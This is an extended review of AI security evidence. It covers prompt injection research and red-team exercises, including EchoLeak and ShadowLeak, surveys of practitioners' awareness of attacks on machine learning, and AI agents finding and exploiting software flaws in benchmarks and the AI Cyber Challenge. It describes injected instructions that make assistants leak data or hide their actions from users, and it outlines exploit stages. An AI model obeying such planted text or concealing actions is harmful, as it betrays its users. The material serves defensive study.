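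Schneier's later writing takes model weaknesses much more seriously. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, written with Barath Raghavan and published in January 2026, calls prompt injection an unsolvable problem that gets worse when a model has tools. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, compares prompt injection to the first stage of a malware campaign. After getting in, the attacker may try to override the model's safety training, find out which services the model can reach, plant instructions in its stored data so they take effect again later, and spread the attack to other users.

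Researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence. In one experiment, they hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, it opened a video call and secretly streamed video from the user's camera. In another, an email assistant copied the malicious instructions into new emails, infecting the recipients' assistants. Neither attack included every stage that Schneier and colleagues describe. Both they and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that some injections will succeed and want to limit the damage. Much of that work is ordinary computer security, so the later position retains a good part of the earlier one.

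### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft has published the most detailed account of testing inside a company. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that covered over 100 products up to October 2024. The products included standalone models and applications built around a model, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants. The account is only partly about security, because the team concentrated on application security in 2021 but later spent more of its time on harmful content, such as a chatbot's replies to a user in distress.

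The seventh of the eight lessons, that language models "amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones", deals most directly with ordinary flaws, such as outdated components and passwords left in program code. One of the five case studies is about an application that processed videos with an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program. A specially made video could cause the server to send requests to internal machines that outsiders can't reach, which is called server-side request forgery. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. A conventional tester could have found the flaw without knowing that the application contained a model.

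Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention a flaw, found by other researchers, that is harder to classify. An eavesdropper could use the lengths of the tokens to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Copilot. The flaw lay in how the services sent their data, and only a change there could fix it. But a tester who knew that language models produce text token by token was more likely to think of it.

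The second lesson, about the model, is that an attacker doesn't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. In one test, a model that read both text and pictures usually refused written requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared in a picture. A model's strengths can also help an attacker. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models followed instructions better, which may have made them more likely to follow malicious ones. The third and sixth lessons are about kinds of harmful output that standard tests miss or that are hard to measure. The remaining four are advice on how to choose tests, when to automate them and what to expect from them.

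Several operations combined both kinds of vulnerability. In one, the testers got a model to reveal the application's internal functions, used hidden instructions to make it write a program that called them, and ran the program to extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that testers who examine only the model may find weaknesses that don't matter in the finished product, and that those who ignore databases and input filters will miss some that do. They do not say how many of their findings were code flaws and how many were model weaknesses, so their experience can't confirm or refute Schneier's prediction about where most attacks will come from.

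They expect layered defences to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as has happened with the buffer overflows of the early 2000s. David C of the NCSC is less hopeful. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, long after the technique became known, because so many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their products, this time without a complete remedy like the one that ended the first.

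### Two public competitions

Microsoft tested its own products with its own staff, while public competitions let many outsiders attack models from different companies under the same rules. The security company Gray Swan ran a large competition in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents that ran on 22 different models. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as a shop or a medical office. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Gray Swan reported that the success rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model.

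Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Both rates are per user session, so they aren't comparable with the 3.4%. The organisers later selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt caused violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%.

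*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor competition, which focused on hidden instructions and defined success more strictly. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that did not reveal it. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times against 13 models. They beat the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find, even in the more resistant models.

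Attacks that worked on strong models usually worked on weak ones, but the reverse was not true. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tests its assistant with a published collection of attacks on weak models may therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant is safe. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions to get around the limits of such fixed tests.

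The success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in daily use. Participants could see the conversation before their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker would have to find out or guess. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could react to the agent's replies might do better. A few skilled participants also produced a large share of the successes.

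Newer models resist prompt injection better, but by very different amounts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes test results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with up to fifteen. The rates for GPT 5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, so the choice of model can change the risk about tenfold.

### EchoLeak

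EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the two kinds of vulnerability can depend on each other in a real product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, and the table outlines its steps. The last column is an inference from the skills each step requires.

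| Step | Which safeguard failed | Who would probably have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email contains instructions that seem meant for the employee | The filter for prompt injection lets the email through | A machine-learning specialist, who knows that rewording can fool such a filter |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and its search retrieves the email along with internal files | Nothing keeps outside text apart from confidential text | A specialist in access control |
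| Copilot obeys the email and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer | The model does not ignore the instructions, and the filter for outside links misses one way of writing them | A machine-learning specialist for the first failure, a web security tester for the second |
| The employee's screen treats the address as a picture and tries to load it | The program loads pictures without asking | A web security tester |
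| The request goes to an approved Microsoft service, which passes it on to the attacker | The list of approved addresses includes a service that fetches pages from elsewhere | A web security tester |

The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee saw at most what looked like a broken picture. In the final step, as in the FFmpeg case, a trusted server made a request on an attacker's behalf. A web tester would know this type of flaw well but might have rated it as minor, because an outsider had no obvious way to put an address into an employee's Copilot window. A machine-learning specialist could have shown that Copilot obeyed a stranger's email and still believed that the data could not get out.

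Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the attack was made public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The attack was demonstrated successfully on a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, and no theft has been reported.

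Specialists disagreed about how new EchoLeak was. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025), writing for the team that found it, acknowledges that the attack chain includes traditional vulnerabilities but proposes a new term, "LLM scope violation", for the step in which an outsider's text makes a model use confidential data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) replied that this was not a new pattern and needed no special name. The practical question is whether existing defences cover it. Ravia argues that a precise name helps people build a precise defence, as "stack overflow" did for one type of buffer overflow.

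Better web security would have stopped this leak, because the data had to pass through the employee's browser, but not every such attack sends data through the browser. In a similar case called ShadowLeak, researchers hid instructions in an email that ChatGPT's research agent read in a user's Gmail account. The agent then visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, about two months after the report, and again there is no sign of any victims.

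### Code flaws in the software that runs models

Companies that run a model on their own machines need a program to load the weights and answer requests, and a popular choice is llama.cpp, which is free and written in C and C++. On 26 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in an optional component that spreads a model's work over several computers. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that an unusual kind of request makes the program skip a size check and write to memory outside the intended area. An attacker who can reach this component over the network needs no password and may be able to run their own code.

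This is the same type of mistake as the FreeBSD flaw, and anyone who can review C code could recognise it without knowing what a model weight is. It also gives an attacker the opportunity Schneier had in mind, because someone who controls the server can read users' questions, copy the model or replace its answers, however well the model resists prompt injection. Users of llama.cpp had a patch two days before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) listed no public exploit, and the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

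Similar programs had flaws that autumn too. In October, Ferris (2026) reported in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that anyone could use up the memory of a server running vLLM, another program for serving models, without logging in. The attack exploited vLLM's support for one particular model. In the same month, Palmer (2026) described in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* two serious flaws in LiteLLM, which many companies use to connect their applications to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An organisation can be exposed to such flaws even if it has never trained a model.

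### What the public record leaves out

These cases don't show how often criminals attack AI systems, or by which route. Code flaws are easier to count. The llama.cpp flaw has a CVE number, a patch and a list of affected versions because users had to update their own copies. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak without its customers doing anything, so outsiders might never have heard of it if Aim Security had kept quiet. Victims also may not notice a prompt injection, because the attacker can tell the agent to hide what it did. The absence of adversarial examples from the AI Incident Database doesn't show how rare they are either, because the database can include only failures that somebody recognised and made public.

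Red teams' findings aren't a representative sample of a system's flaws, because the teams choose their targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm that would matter most in a product and working backwards to ways of causing it. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but their findings then reflect what they were looking for. In Gray Swan's competitions, the organisers supplied simulated tools and fixed the places where an attacker could insert text. Participants were there to manipulate the model, so the results can't show whether a flaw in the surrounding software would have been an easier way in.

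A better comparison would let attackers choose between attacking the model and attacking the software around it, and would record how much time and money they spent on each. Of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three reported any cost in money, and none counted the attackers' own time.

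## Interviews and surveys of AI developers and security staff

Researchers have mostly used interviews and surveys to find out whether the people who build and defend AI systems are prepared for attacks on models, which red-team tests and incident records do not establish. Most of these studies are small and date from before companies put language models into ordinary products, so they are more useful for explaining why a developer might ignore a model weakness than for counting how many do so today.

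### Early surveys of organisations and developers

In the first of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. In some cases these were the same person. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, and most of the others worked in sensitive fields such as health care, banking and government.

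All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. But only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried more about targeted phishing and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Later researchers often cite the study by Siva Kumar and colleagues as evidence that nearly every organisation lacked the tools to protect its models. The study gives the figure as 25 of 28 in its introduction and 22 of 25 in its results, which exclude three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. The two proportions are almost the same. A bigger problem is that the results table covers a different question, whether the organisation secured its machine-learning systems at all. Three said yes and 22 said no. Those that said no may have lacked tools, but they may also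 have had other priorities.

When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would do the most harm, ten chose data poisoning and six chose theft of a model. Only two chose adversarial examples, although *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that most academic research on attacks is about them. The interviewers suspect that people thought of poisoning because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse.

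*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed individual practitioners online between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. The researchers scored each respondent's awareness based on familiarity with various attacks and defences, and they concluded that awareness was relatively low. The score can't show this by itself, because it runs from 0 for the least aware respondent to 1 for the most aware and so only compares respondents with each other. More direct evidence is that 24% had never heard of any of the four kinds of attack in the questionnaire.

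About two-thirds of respondents said that securing their models was important or very important, but they were no more aware of attacks than the other respondents. Awareness rose modestly with years of experience in machine learning (a rank correlation of 0.36) and had no clear link with education level. Only 30% had learned about the subject at university. The respondents were unpaid volunteers who knew the survey was about security, so practitioners in general may well have known less.

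### How developers picture an attack

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at small European companies to draw the steps of a machine-learning project and show where an attacker might interfere. Many mixed up attacks on models with attacks on ordinary software. One began to discuss adversarial examples and ended up talking about the access keys for the company's systems. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library, not a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data.

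Worrying about stolen keys and malicious libraries is reasonable, since both cause breaches. But a developer who thinks only of these will protect the server and assume the model is safe too.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found the same confusion among 21 data scientists and engineers they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. One worked for a company that let outsiders send inputs to its models. This participant thought an attacker would have to get deep into the company's systems to use adversarial examples, but access to the public service can be enough. Another relied on the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models, but the firm's own clients could query those models and might have extracted sensitive financial data from the answers.

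Such misunderstandings arose even after the interviewers had defined the attacks and given examples, and clearing them up took a detailed discussion. A short awareness course might therefore leave people with the wrong idea of what they need to defend.

Developers sometimes protect a model without meaning to. Eight of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study mentioned measures that make a model harder to attack, such as having people check the data or retraining the model on difficult cases. They had often introduced these measures to improve the model's accuracy, so a survey question about "defences" could easily miss them.

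In one respect, the developers had a more realistic view than many researchers. Most of them described a chain of steps, sometimes with several models in a row, while academic studies usually attack a single model in isolation. Microsoft's red team later came to the same view as the developers through its tests.

### Why developers dismiss attacks

Developers may also ignore attacks on models because they have never come across one. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17%) said yes. Only five described an attack on a model. Three of them reported manipulated inputs, but two of those three, both discussing self-driving vehicles, doubted that the manipulation was deliberate. The other two described poisoning. In one case, workers who labelled training data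 felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the job. The remaining answers described data breaches and ordinary attacks, or were too vague to classify.

About half of the respondents thought it unlikely that anyone would attack their AI systems in the next 12 months, and 17% thought it likely. Grosse and colleagues then described particular attacks and asked why each did or did not matter. The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing data poisoning was that outsiders had no access to their training data. One respondent's data, for example, came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. Some dismissed model extraction because they replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless.

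If these answers are true, they are good reasons to spend money elsewhere. A company doesn't have a security gap if nobody can carry out the attack it ignores, so a survey that counts every undefended model as a failure will exaggerate the problem. Some other respondents mistakenly cited the high quality of their training data as a reason to dismiss adversarial examples, which alter the input to a model that has already been trained. Grosse and colleagues did not inspect any of the systems, so nobody knows how many of the dismissals were justified.

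### Does a security background make developers more concerned?

A comparison of industry and academia from February 2026 seems to show that it does. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, whom they found through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. They tested five hypotheses:

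- A background in security, privacy or machine learning influences concern about attacks on models.
- Professionals learn about these attacks through capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden code.
- Companies' current security policies deal properly with the attacks.
- Non-technical factors such as money and ethics affect whether companies adopt defences.
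- Technical factors such as accuracy and speed affect this too.

The answers were consistent with the last two hypotheses but did not support the second or third. None of the professionals mentioned contests as a way to keep up with the subject; they used online courses, blogs and social media. Kakkad and colleagues' main result, on the first hypothesis, was that concern was related to a background in security but not to one in machine learning.

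Their own figures do not support this. Participants who had not studied security were more likely to rate it "extremely relevant" to machine learning. Three of those five did so, compared with one of the seven who had studied it. The other six who had studied security rated it "moderately relevant". Of the remaining two who had not, one chose "moderately relevant" and one chose a weaker answer.

The statistics also contain an error. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as unusual as the one observed. There are 792 ways to pick seven people out of 12, and 28 of them would give exactly the split above:

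28 / 792 = 0.035

Kakkad and colleagues treat this as the result of the test and, because it is below the usual threshold of 0.05, as evidence of a link. But the test requires adding every other split that is equally or less likely. That brings the number of ways to 57:

57 / 792 = 0.072

This is above the threshold. They also report links with years of security experience (p = 0.017) and with an education in privacy (p = 0.001), but the full test on their tables gives p = 0.80 and p = 0.73, which is no evidence of a link. However, a sample of 12 is too small to rule out a link.

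### Security staff and models

Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected popular machine-learning toolkits, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against manipulated inputs. The analysts were used to ordinary software, where a library from Google or Facebook has usually had thorough security testing. But an attacker may be able to fool a model even if the toolkit used to build it has flawless code.

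Analysts also had little information about what was happening inside machine-learning systems. An operating system, by contrast, keeps a record whenever a program starts, and security staff can search these records for signs of an intruder.

More recent evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 analysts, engineers, red teamers and managers from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for routine work such as writing reports and summarising threat information. But a majority did not want to use them to detect attacks or analyse incidents, because the models lacked technical depth and did not know enough about the organisation.

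The participants blamed these limits less on the models than on their own organisations, which were not ready for the technology, and on people's tendency to rely on it too much. False alarms are a common complaint about conventional security tools, but with language models participants worried more about real attacks that the model would miss and nobody would check for. They were still keen to adopt the technology, partly because they felt competition left them little choice.

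These are opinions, and Thurner and colleagues did not measure how many attacks a model would have missed. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earliest participants were judging much weaker models than the last participants were.

The interviews were about using AI for security work and only indirectly about protecting AI systems, but they suggest that security staff have become more aware of attacks on models since 2020. Thurner and colleagues had left prompt injection and data poisoning off their list of risks to discuss, but participants kept bringing them up. Everyone in the study had experience with language models, so awareness may be lower among other security staff.

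The difference between using AI and securing it also matters for workforce surveys, such as those from ISC2 and the SANS Institute, which ask what skills security teams lack. An employer who reports a shortage of "AI skills" may want someone who can use a language model to sort through alerts, someone who can find weaknesses in a model, or both. ISC2 and SANS also sell training and certificates, so they have a commercial interest in the shortages they report.

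Grosse and colleagues came closer to counting people with expertise in both AI and security. Of their 139 respondents, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 35% of security and 29% of attacks on machine learning. Only 17% reported all three. The respondents were people who work with AI, so the survey can't show how many security specialists understand models.

### Knowledge, ownership and tools

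Researchers explain the lack of protection in three ways. Developers may not know about the attacks, they may have no reason or responsibility to deal with them, or they may lack suitable tools. Mink and colleagues found evidence for all three.

Nearly half of the participants had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across the attacks in university courses, but none of them could describe a specific defence.

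Responsibility was just as unclear. Some participants thought the job belonged to the security department, others to the web developers or the company's owner. One described the security team and the data scientists as living in "two different sets of worlds". Several lacked time for the work, and some knew their clients would not accept a defence that made a model less accurate. Only one person, who worked on military data, reported having colleagues who specialised in machine learning security.

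Many participants said they would look for a ready-made defence in the libraries or cloud services they already used, but none of them knew of one.

| Study | Missing knowledge | Missing incentives or ownership | Missing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 28 organisations | Five had a working knowledge of the attacks | Six would assign staff | 22 of 25 said they lacked the right tools |
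| Boenisch and colleagues, 83 practitioners | 24% had heard of none of four attacks | In some companies of every size, nobody was responsible | Few had used any of eight security and privacy libraries |
| Bieringer and colleagues, 15 practitioners | Many confused attacks on models with other attacks | Four said that the risk was someone else's concern | Little evidence |
| Grosse and colleagues, 139 practitioners | 29% reported knowledge of the attacks | Half thought an attack within a year unlikely | Little evidence |
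| Mink and colleagues, 21 practitioners | Nearly half had not heard of the attacks | Unclear responsibility, little time or money | Nobody knew of a ready-made defence |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 12 professionals | Several wanted more training for developers | Most expected security measures to affect accuracy | Little evidence |

The three explanations are hard to separate. A company that makes nobody responsible for attacks on models has little reason to train its staff or look for tools. Staff who complain that tools are missing may also not know which tools exist. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed several free programs for testing models in 2020, and Boenisch and colleagues asked about libraries that anyone could download. The complaint is still partly fair, because Boenisch and colleagues considered many of these libraries hard to use, poorly documented and suitable only for very specific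 cases.

Telling people about attacks on machine learning may not be enough to make them protect their systems. Grosse and colleagues found that people who reported knowing about such attacks also had more protective measures in place, but these people may have learned about the attacks because their employer already took them seriously. After Mink and colleagues explained the attacks, some participants wanted to learn more, while others still regarded security as a separate field that did not concern them.

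A lack of ownership has the strongest support of the three. People usually know whether anyone has asked them to work on their models' security, even though they may be poor judges of how secure the models are. A lack of ownership would also explain why 28 organisations called the security of AI important while only six were willing to assign staff to it.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that AI agents have become too complex for typical developers to secure, so researchers should supply protection that works without expert knowledge. One example is a ready-made sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach. This would help a developer who knows nothing about prompt injection to contain a hijacked agent. The company would still have to decide who is responsible for determining which files and services the agent needs.

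### What people's answers can establish

Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what people believe, what their employers ask of them and whom they expect to deal with an attack, but they can't establish how secure a system is. An employer may report a shortage of experts without ever having had a breach, and a confident team may have missed one. A perceived shortage is still a reason to look for failures.

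Some of the studies show how unreliable the answers can be. Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some were very concerned about it. One of Bieringer and colleagues' participants claimed good knowledge of attacks on machine learning but seemed unsure what poisoning applied to. Another, who claimed no knowledge, correctly explained how to copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and training another model on its answers.

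Repeated citation of the same studies can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* says awareness among practitioners is generally low, but it bases this on earlier studies, including the survey by Boenisch and colleagues. Kakkad and colleagues describe the same survey as 72 interviews, but it was an online questionnaire with 83 respondents.

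In the second part of their study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges, with 15 minutes for each. Ten of the students specialised in information security and two in AI. In the easier challenge, students had to add sentences to a model's training data until it classified products with enough confidence, and 12 succeeded. In the harder one, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake one product for another, and nobody succeeded.

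Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security. About half thought 15 minutes had been enough for the harder challenge, so lack of time may not fully explain the failures. But the study had no comparison group of machine-learning specialists, and the students did not try an ordinary hacking task of similar difficulty, so it is unclear whether they failed because they lacked knowledge of machine learning or because the puzzle was too hard.

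## How AI agents find and exploit software flaws, and how they score in controlled tests

Researchers can test an AI agent's security skills directly by giving it a program with a known flaw, or a whole simulated network, and seeing whether it breaks in. They have run many such tests since 2025, and scores have risen so fast that some tests became too easy within months.

### How an agent finds a flaw

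The harness organises the search. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for finding flaws in important software, mentions a harness that maps a codebase, starts separate agents to scan parts of it, sorts their findings and writes reports. Another tool picks out the parts an attacker would most likely target, so that the agents look there first. For example, code that handles messages from strangers would rank above code that prints a help page.

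An agent then reads its part of the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the code never checks whether an incoming message fits in the buffer. It writes an input that should make the program misbehave if the hypothesis is right, and runs the program on it. If the program behaves normally, the agent revises the hypothesis or looks elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes a very simple version of this process. Anthropic's researchers put a program in an isolated container, asked the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model could run the program and use a debugger, which shows what is in memory as the program runs.

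Testers usually build a version of the program that stops at the first invalid memory access and records where it happened. This check matters because a language model can write a detailed, convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and investigating every report by hand could easily take longer than the search. Flaws that cause no crash need a different check. For instance, to confirm that a program fails to protect private files, the agent can log in as one user and try to open another user's file.

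Many inputs can trigger the same flaw, so the harness also has to merge duplicates. It can compare crash records or ask a language model whether two reports describe the same flaw.

Finally, an agent works out the cause and writes a patch. The harness rebuilds the program, checks that the input no longer does harm, and runs the project's tests to see whether everything else still works. A bad patch can pass all these checks, for example by blocking one harmful input without fixing the underlying flaw. The security company Endor Labs tested whether agents could repair real vulnerabilities without breaking the software. Claude Fable 5 kept the software working in 59.8% of cases but produced a secure fix in only 19.0%.

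### Why agents find flaws that fuzzers miss

The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in August 2025, produced seven systems of this kind, and their code is public. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares them. BugBuster relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing the first inputs. RoboDuck had agents list suspected flaws, discard the unlikely ones and try to prove the rest. Buttercup split the work into small, fixed tasks that cheaper models could handle.

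In five of the seven systems, language models pass their results to the fuzzer. An agent may write an input that gets close to a flaw without triggering it, and the fuzzer can then try thousands of variations. In three of these five systems, the fuzzer also helps the models, for example by reporting which parts of the program its inputs have reached. An agent that has read the code can often identify why the fuzzer is stuck. For the date field in Black and colleagues' example, a model can write a valid date in the year 2000.

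Reading also helps with logic errors. Suppose a website checks that a customer has logged in before it shows an invoice, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. The flaw doesn't crash the program, so an ordinary fuzzer won't report it. A reader who understands what invoices are for will notice the missing check.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well fuzzing alone would have done in the competition. It found 30 of the 40 flaws that the organisers had planted in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. This is partly because Java prevents most memory errors, and many flaws in Java programs come from using a powerful function unsafely. Java programs also tend to expect highly structured inputs, and the fuzzer started from worse examples than it did for C.

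In 2024, Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's security and AI researchers, found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program installed on most phones. The researchers had given the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked whether flaws similar to known ones remained elsewhere in the code. An attacker might have been able to exploit the flaw, but SQLite's developers fixed it before releasing the affected version. The researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time.

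### From a flaw to a working exploit

An input that triggers a memory flaw often only crashes the program. To take over the program, an attacker has to control what ends up in memory and where, and modern systems make this difficult. They load programs at random addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where the code and data are. They can also place a secret value in front of the return address and halt the program if the value changes. Browsers confine web page code to a sandbox, so an attacker who gains control inside it still has to escape.

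An agent can find a missing size check on a buffer by reading the source code. But an exploit depends on what lies next to that buffer in memory while the program runs, which the source code doesn't show. The attacker usually has to combine several small gains, and one wrong guess can crash the program.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this process into 16 steps in five stages. Its test covers flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

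| Stage | What the agent has to do | How the test checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | Run the lines of code that the official patch changed | It records which lines ran |
| Trigger it | Make the vulnerable version fail but not the repaired one | It runs the same input on both |
| Gain limited control | Read and change chosen memory inside the sandbox | It hides a random number there and asks for it |
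| Gain wider control | Do the same outside the sandbox and learn where parts of the program are | It hides another number outside, and checks the locations |
| Take over | Redirect the program and run the attacker's own code | It looks for a jump to an address that the agent could not know beforehand |

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went through most of these stages. The agent received five lines of code that made a test version of V8 stop with an internal error but caused only a harmless error message in the normal version. It worked out the underlying mistake and wrote a variant that made the normal version read memory it shouldn't. It then learned enough about the memory layout to make V8 start a program that was supposed to be off limits. The researchers had turned off address randomisation and the sandbox for this test, and GPT-5.4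 failed when they turned them back on.

Exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are even harder to write. Every running program shares the kernel's memory, so the contents of that memory keep changing, and many kernel flaws depend on split-second timing. A failed attempt usually crashes the whole machine and leaves few clues about what went wrong.

Models can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic's researchers gave two models the same flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic reports that its later model Opus 5 got better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

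Defenders can also use exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. A team with hundreds of unfixed flaws can start with those an agent has exploited, since these are clearly dangerous. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that a flaw can wait, because another agent, or the same one with more time, might succeed.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, such as curl, which transfers files, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws for the competition, basing them on old ones, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

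A system earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed and up to six for a patch, because a patch helps developers more. It also earned points for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct and for linking findings that belonged together. Late answers lost up to half their value, and a system with many wrong answers lost part of its score.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides on the results, gives 77% and 61%. Both pairs of percentages are based on 54 flaws found and 43 patched, but DARPA's fit a total of 63 planted flaws, while the slides use 70. The other seven were probably in five challenges that the organisers did not score and that Zhang and colleagues leave out.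 DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 out of 54 is about 80%.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the health agency that co-organised the contest, reports that six were in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and that the teams supplied 11 patches. Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the six C flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 more vulnerabilities in a follow-up that ran until March 2026, in which DARPA paid them to use their systems on important software.

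DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay for reports of new flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is misleading. The slides show that the $152 is the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a set of links between them. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, which works out as

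359,000 / 54 ≈ $6,600

for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. This overstates what a single system would cost, because seven teams were often finding the same flaws. It also leaves out the two years that people spent on building the systems. Language models accounted for only $82,000 of the total.

The competition also tested reliability. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Buttercup, but gained most of its lead after close rivals had stopped working. RoboDuck came third only because it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate answers. One system submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

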